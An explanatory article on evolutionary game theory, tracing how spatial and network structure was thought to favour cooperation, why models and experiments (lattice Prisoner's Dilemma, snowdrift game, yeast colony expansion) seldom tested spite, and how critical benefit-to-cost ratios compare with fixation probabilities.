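The other main candidates for spite are insects. In some parasitic wasps, a female lays one male and one female egg in a host insect, and each egg divides into many genetically identical larvae. The resulting brothers and sisters compete for food inside the host. Some larvae, mostly female, develop early into soldiers that kill larvae of the opposite sex and never reproduce. Gardner classes this as spite because a soldier is less closely related to its victims than to its average competitor in the host. Soldiers give up reproduction permanently, so this case avoids the main objection to bacteriocins. Fire-ant workers that kill queens are already sterile, so the killing does not reduce their number of offspring, and a lifetime loss of fitness is harder to show. They do illustrate how local competition could help a greenbeard gene start to spread. When only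 a few queens compete in one place, the gene can exceed its threshold there by chance, even if it is very rare in the whole population.

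## Why structure was expected to produce cooperation

Research on structured populations began with the idea that neighbours can benefit from one another's help. Living close together can also help spite to spread, through local competition, but most later models were built to explain cooperation, and few allowed harmful behaviour to appear.

### Clusters on a lattice

The expectation that structure produces cooperation goes back largely to a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Robert May. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) describes and re-examines their model. Players on a square lattice play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their eight nearest neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T (between 1 and 2) from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Each player then copies the neighbour with the highest total payoff, if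 that payoff is higher than its own. Cooperation would die out at any T above 1 in a large mixed population, but on the lattice it survived at many of these values.

Cooperators survive by forming clusters. At a straight edge between cooperators and defectors, an edge cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and gets a payoff of 5, while an edge defector has three and gets 3T. The cluster therefore grows when T is below 5/3. In the donation game, the edge cooperator gets 5b − 8c and the edge defector gets 3b, so the cluster grows when b exceeds 4c.

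By the same count for harm, the social side always advances at a straight edge between spiteful and social individuals, because a spiteful individual there loses 8c + 5h and a social one loses 3h. Clustering, which protects helpers from defectors, exposes spiteful individuals to harm from one another. A lone spiteful individual can keep its strategy if h exceeds 8c, since it then loses less than any of its neighbours. But it cannot spread, because each of those neighbours has another neighbour that loses nothing, and copies that one instead.

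Nowak and May's game was a mild version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a cooperator who meets a defector gets no less than a defector would. In 1993, Huberman and Glance objected that the result depended on all players updating at once. When they updated players one at a time, cooperation disappeared at one of the values of T that Nowak and May had studied. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with a range of other cases in which space still helped cooperation. Roca and colleagues later confirmed that timing seldom matters, and that Huberman and Glance's example belongs to a small set of games where it does.

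### How the result became a general belief

Many more studies followed, first on lattices and then on networks in which a few individuals have very many links. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2007), wrote that work on the Prisoner's Dilemma on lattices had led to a "general belief that spatial structure is beneficial for cooperation". The rule that help succeeds when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours made this belief easy to state. In 2008, Roca and colleagues summarised the view of spatial structure at the time as "in general it promotes cooperation". Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013), introducing an experiment on bacteria in *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, wrote that numerous theoretical studies suggest structure is "critical for cooperation to persist". More recently, *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* stated that networks with highly connected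 hubs can "substantially promote cooperation".

This belief rested mostly on studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Roca and colleagues cite 16 studies of that game on lattices and networks, six of the snowdrift game and three of the Stag Hunt, where a player does best by matching the partner's choice. They say the lists are incomplete, but the imbalance is clear. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a 2007 review by Szabó and Fáth, has a chapter of about 30 pages on the Prisoner's Dilemma and covers the snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt in short appendix entries.

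### The snowdrift game

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli challenged the belief in 2004 with the snowdrift game, which seems more favourable to cooperation. Two drivers are stuck on a blocked road. Each gains b once it is clear, and they split the cost c if both shovel. If b exceeds c, a driver whose partner refuses to shovel does better shovelling alone than doing nothing. In a large mixed population, cooperators and defectors therefore coexist, and the share of cooperators is 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c). With b = 3 and c = 2, half of the population cooperates.

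Hauert and Doebeli found that on a lattice this share rose slightly when r was low but fell at medium and high values, and that cooperators died out when r was high enough. In *Cooperation in structured populations*, an online tutorial on the work, Hauert (2004) warns against "the established view that spatial structure is necessarily beneficial for cooperation". The tutorial's simulations, on the website EvoLudo, show why the games differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, surviving cooperators form compact clusters. In the snowdrift game, individuals do best by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so the clusters break into thin branches that defectors can exploit from both sides.

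Taylor and Day (2004) pointed out in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary published with the paper, that biologists had long understood structure to be "a mixed blessing", because similar individuals also compete with one another. Taylor had shown in 1992 that this competition can exactly cancel the benefit of structure to cooperation. Theorists who worked on kinship therefore already had a reason to doubt that structure generally helps cooperation, though their doubt did not concern whether it might favour harm.

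The snowdrift result also depends on the timing of updates when individuals cooperate with some probability instead of always or never. When Hauert and Doebeli updated everyone at once, cooperation on the lattice was about 10 per cent in a case where a mixed population would sustain 30 per cent, but the lattice increased cooperation when they updated individuals one at a time.

### A systematic comparison

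Roca and colleagues suspected that studies disagreed because each combined a different game, network and update rule. They simulated 1,681 two-player games that covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, the snowdrift game, the Stag Hunt and the Harmony game, in which cooperating is always the better choice. Each population had 10,000 members, half of them cooperators at the start, and they ran each game 100 times on every structure. They compared lattices with four, six or eight neighbours per individual to random networks with the same number of neighbours, to separate the effect of space from the effect of having few partners.

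The table compares a lattice where each player has eight neighbours to a mixed population, under two of the rules. Under the replicator rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour did better, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

| Game | Replicator rule | Copying the best neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Hardly any effect | More cooperation |
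| **Snowdrift** | Less cooperation | More cooperation |
| **Stag Hunt** | Much more cooperation | Almost full cooperation |

Nowak and May had players copy the best neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule, so much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from the update rules rather than the games. The general belief that structure favours cooperation rested on its benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which practically disappeared under every rule except copying the best neighbour. The Stag Hunt was the only game in which space helped cooperation under all the main rules, though it helped much less under one of them.

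Roca and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that the share of cooperators around an individual can differ from the share in the whole population. In a Stag Hunt, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators can do well even if cooperation is too rare to succeed overall, and its cluster can grow. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff however many neighbours cooperate, so raising the local share of cooperators changes little unless the update rule gives clusters an extra advantage.

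Space affected cooperation more than a random network did only when many of an individual's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. Two neighbours of the same individual are never linked on the lattice with four neighbours, but have about a 40 per cent chance of being linked on the other two lattices. This clustering lets a new cooperator join an existing group of cooperators. Under the weak selection assumed in the work on fixed networks, the same clustering can instead favour spite in very small populations. Roca and colleagues also found that weak selection reduces the effect of space on cooperation. They concluded that general laws are implausible and that each practical problem needs a model of its own game, structure and update rule.

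### How study design hides spite

Most of these models give individuals two options, to help or not to help. If help fails, defection wins, and the model doesn't show whether harm would have done better still. In a population of three, for example, defection beats help at any benefit, whether the network is a triangle or a line. Yet under death-birth updating, only the triangle can favour spite, a difference that a study with only help and defection would not reveal.

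The definition of the game can rule out harm from the start. McAvoy and Allen follow the usual practice of defining the donation game by b > c > 0 and asking when selection favours the type that gives b. Their formulas are linear in b, so they also apply to negative values, but in this framing a negative critical ratio appears only as a failure of cooperation. Allen and colleagues had to read such ratios as thresholds for harm before their census could show that at least half of all small networks can favour spite. Forber and Smead's paradox likewise depends on making it costly to withhold a benefit, which turns an ordinary defector into a spiteful individual.

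Roca and colleagues did include spite, without calling it that. On their scale, where two social individuals get 1 each and two spiteful ones get 0, the Prisoner's Delight is part of the Harmony game. With a harm of 4 and a cost of 1, a social individual gets 0.2 against a spiteful one, which gets 0.8. Their grid contains 19 such games, with harms of up to 19 times the cost. Under the replicator rule, structure had a negligible effect on the Harmony game, and cooperation prevailed. But in a mixed population of 10,000, spite requires a harm of more than 9,999 times the cost. The simulations therefore show that moderate harm fails in a large population, as already expected from Hamilton's argument, but provide little evidence about small populations.

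Experiments often have the same limitation. Hol and colleagues compared normal *E. coli* with a mutant that exploits them, in well-mixed flasks and in tiny artificial habitats, and found that spatial structure helped the two to coexist. This is good evidence that structure can protect cooperators. But the experiment included only cooperators and cheaters, so it could not show whether the same habitats would also have protected a strain that reduces its own fitness to harm others.

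### Why harm may still be at a disadvantage

Study design explains only part of the expectation, because some kinds of structure do work against harm. Roca and colleagues cite Ohtsuki and Nowak's result that, under weak selection, a very large random network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours acts like a mixed population with adjusted payoffs. In the Prisoner's Delight, when a social individual meets a spiteful one, the unadjusted payoffs are 1 for the social individual and 4 for the spiteful one. With eight neighbours, the adjustment raises the social individual's payoff by 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the update rule, and lowers the spiteful one's by the same amount. This reduces the relative advantage that spite depends on.

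Groups of harmers also produce fewer offspring than groups of helpers. This makes no difference in a model where every site is always full, but it can decide the outcome when a population spreads into empty space. Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) studied this with yeast in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*. Yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down sucrose, and neighbouring cells can use the resulting sugars. The researchers made a defector strain that lacks the enzyme but resists a drug that slows growth. The drug slowed only the cooperators, so its dose set how much growth a cell lost by cooperating.

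In shaken liquid, cooperators with this disadvantage declined at every starting frequency. On agar, where colonies spread outwards, they declined at first and then increased, even from a starting frequency of 1 per cent. Only a few cells at the edge of a colony gave rise to the next part of it, so the frontier soon divided by chance into sectors of one strain each. Sectors of cooperators grew faster and spread sideways, crowding out their neighbours. When the researchers replaced sucrose with glucose, which made the enzyme useless, cooperators did not increase.

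Simulations supported this explanation. Each site on the lattice held up to 50 individuals, and a tenth of the starting population cooperated. Cooperators did no better at the frontier than expected by chance when the population could spread only along a line one site wide. They did much better on a lattice 25 sites wide, where neighbouring groups could compete for empty space.

Van Dyken and colleagues then extended the argument to spite by calculation. They measure costs and harms as fractions of the normal growth rate. In a group where everyone is spiteful, the growth rate is 1 − c − h, and the speed of the group's frontier is proportional to the square root of this number. Social individuals left behind the frontier can invade, because they save the cost c, and their invasion advances at a speed proportional to the square root of c. Once spite has taken over the frontier of a population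 spreading along a line, it therefore stays ahead when 1 − c − h > c, or

h < 1 − 2c.

If the cost is 0.1 and the harm 0.4, the spiteful frontier advances at 71 per cent of a social frontier's speed, while the social individuals behind it advance at only 32 per cent. They cannot catch up, even though they do better wherever the two types meet.

This condition sets a maximum for the harm, whereas the usual conditions for spite set a minimum. Harm gives no advantage here and only slows the frontier. Spite must first take over the frontier by chance, against selection. It then survives because its rivals are too far behind. In two dimensions, the social sectors beside a spiteful sector advance at full speed and eventually surround it, so the same calculation implies that selection removes spite.

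The evidence for these two claims is much weaker than the evidence for cooperation. The yeast experiments and the simulations compared only cooperators and defectors. The conclusions about spite come from the formulas for speed, and Van Dyken and colleagues say the effect still needs a full study. The closest experiment is Inglis and colleagues' test of global competition between tubes that each held one strain. The toxin producers died out in that test because making the toxin lowered their own fitness, not because of any harm it did.

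The argument also assumes that harmers harm one another. Strains that are immune to their own toxin and conditionally spiteful individuals avoid this. A sector of such individuals would lag behind only as much as the ability to do harm slows their own reproduction, and it could kill rivals along its borders. The advantage of productive groups also lasts only while there is empty space to occupy, and it requires offspring to settle close to their parents, because sectors never form if offspring travel far.

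### What a critical ratio leaves out

If both help and harm can succeed on some structures, one way to compare the structures is to rank them by their critical ratios. Peña and colleagues proposed in 2016 that this ranking could order models of population structure by their potential to promote cooperation. McAvoy and Allen object that the ratio shows when selection starts to favour a behaviour but not how strongly it does so.

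Under weak selection, the change in a mutant's fixation probability is proportional to the benefit multiplied by one number, minus the cost multiplied by another. The critical ratio is the second number divided by the first. Suppose the numbers are 1 and 2 for one network and 3 and 9 for another. The critical ratios are then 2 and 3, so selection favours cooperation at a lower benefit-to-cost ratio on the first network. But if the benefit is 10 and the cost is 1, the second network increases the fixation probability more, because 30 − 9 = 21 is greater than 10 − 2 = 8. McAvoy and Allen found two irregular networks of 50 individuals where, at a benefit of ten times the cost, the one with the higher critical ratio increased a cooperator's chance of taking over by more.

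The problem does not arise when comparing regular networks of the same size under death-birth updating. There, a single helpful mutant's fixation probability is

1/N + (δ/2N) × [b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)],

where N is the population size, k is the number of neighbours and δ is the strength of selection. The number that multiplies the cost is always N − 2, so a lower positive ratio always means a larger effect at a given benefit and cost.

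The formula also shows that a helpful mutant can do much better than an equally harmful one, even when each is in a network that favours its behaviour. In a population of 100, with a cost of 1 and δ = 0.001, a mutant that gives a benefit of 10 on a lattice with four neighbours has a 1.066 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant. With the same values, a spiteful mutant that does 10 units of harm has only a 0.956 per cent chance in a complete network, the regular network most favourable to spite. It would have to do about 232 units of harm to reach 1.066 per cent.
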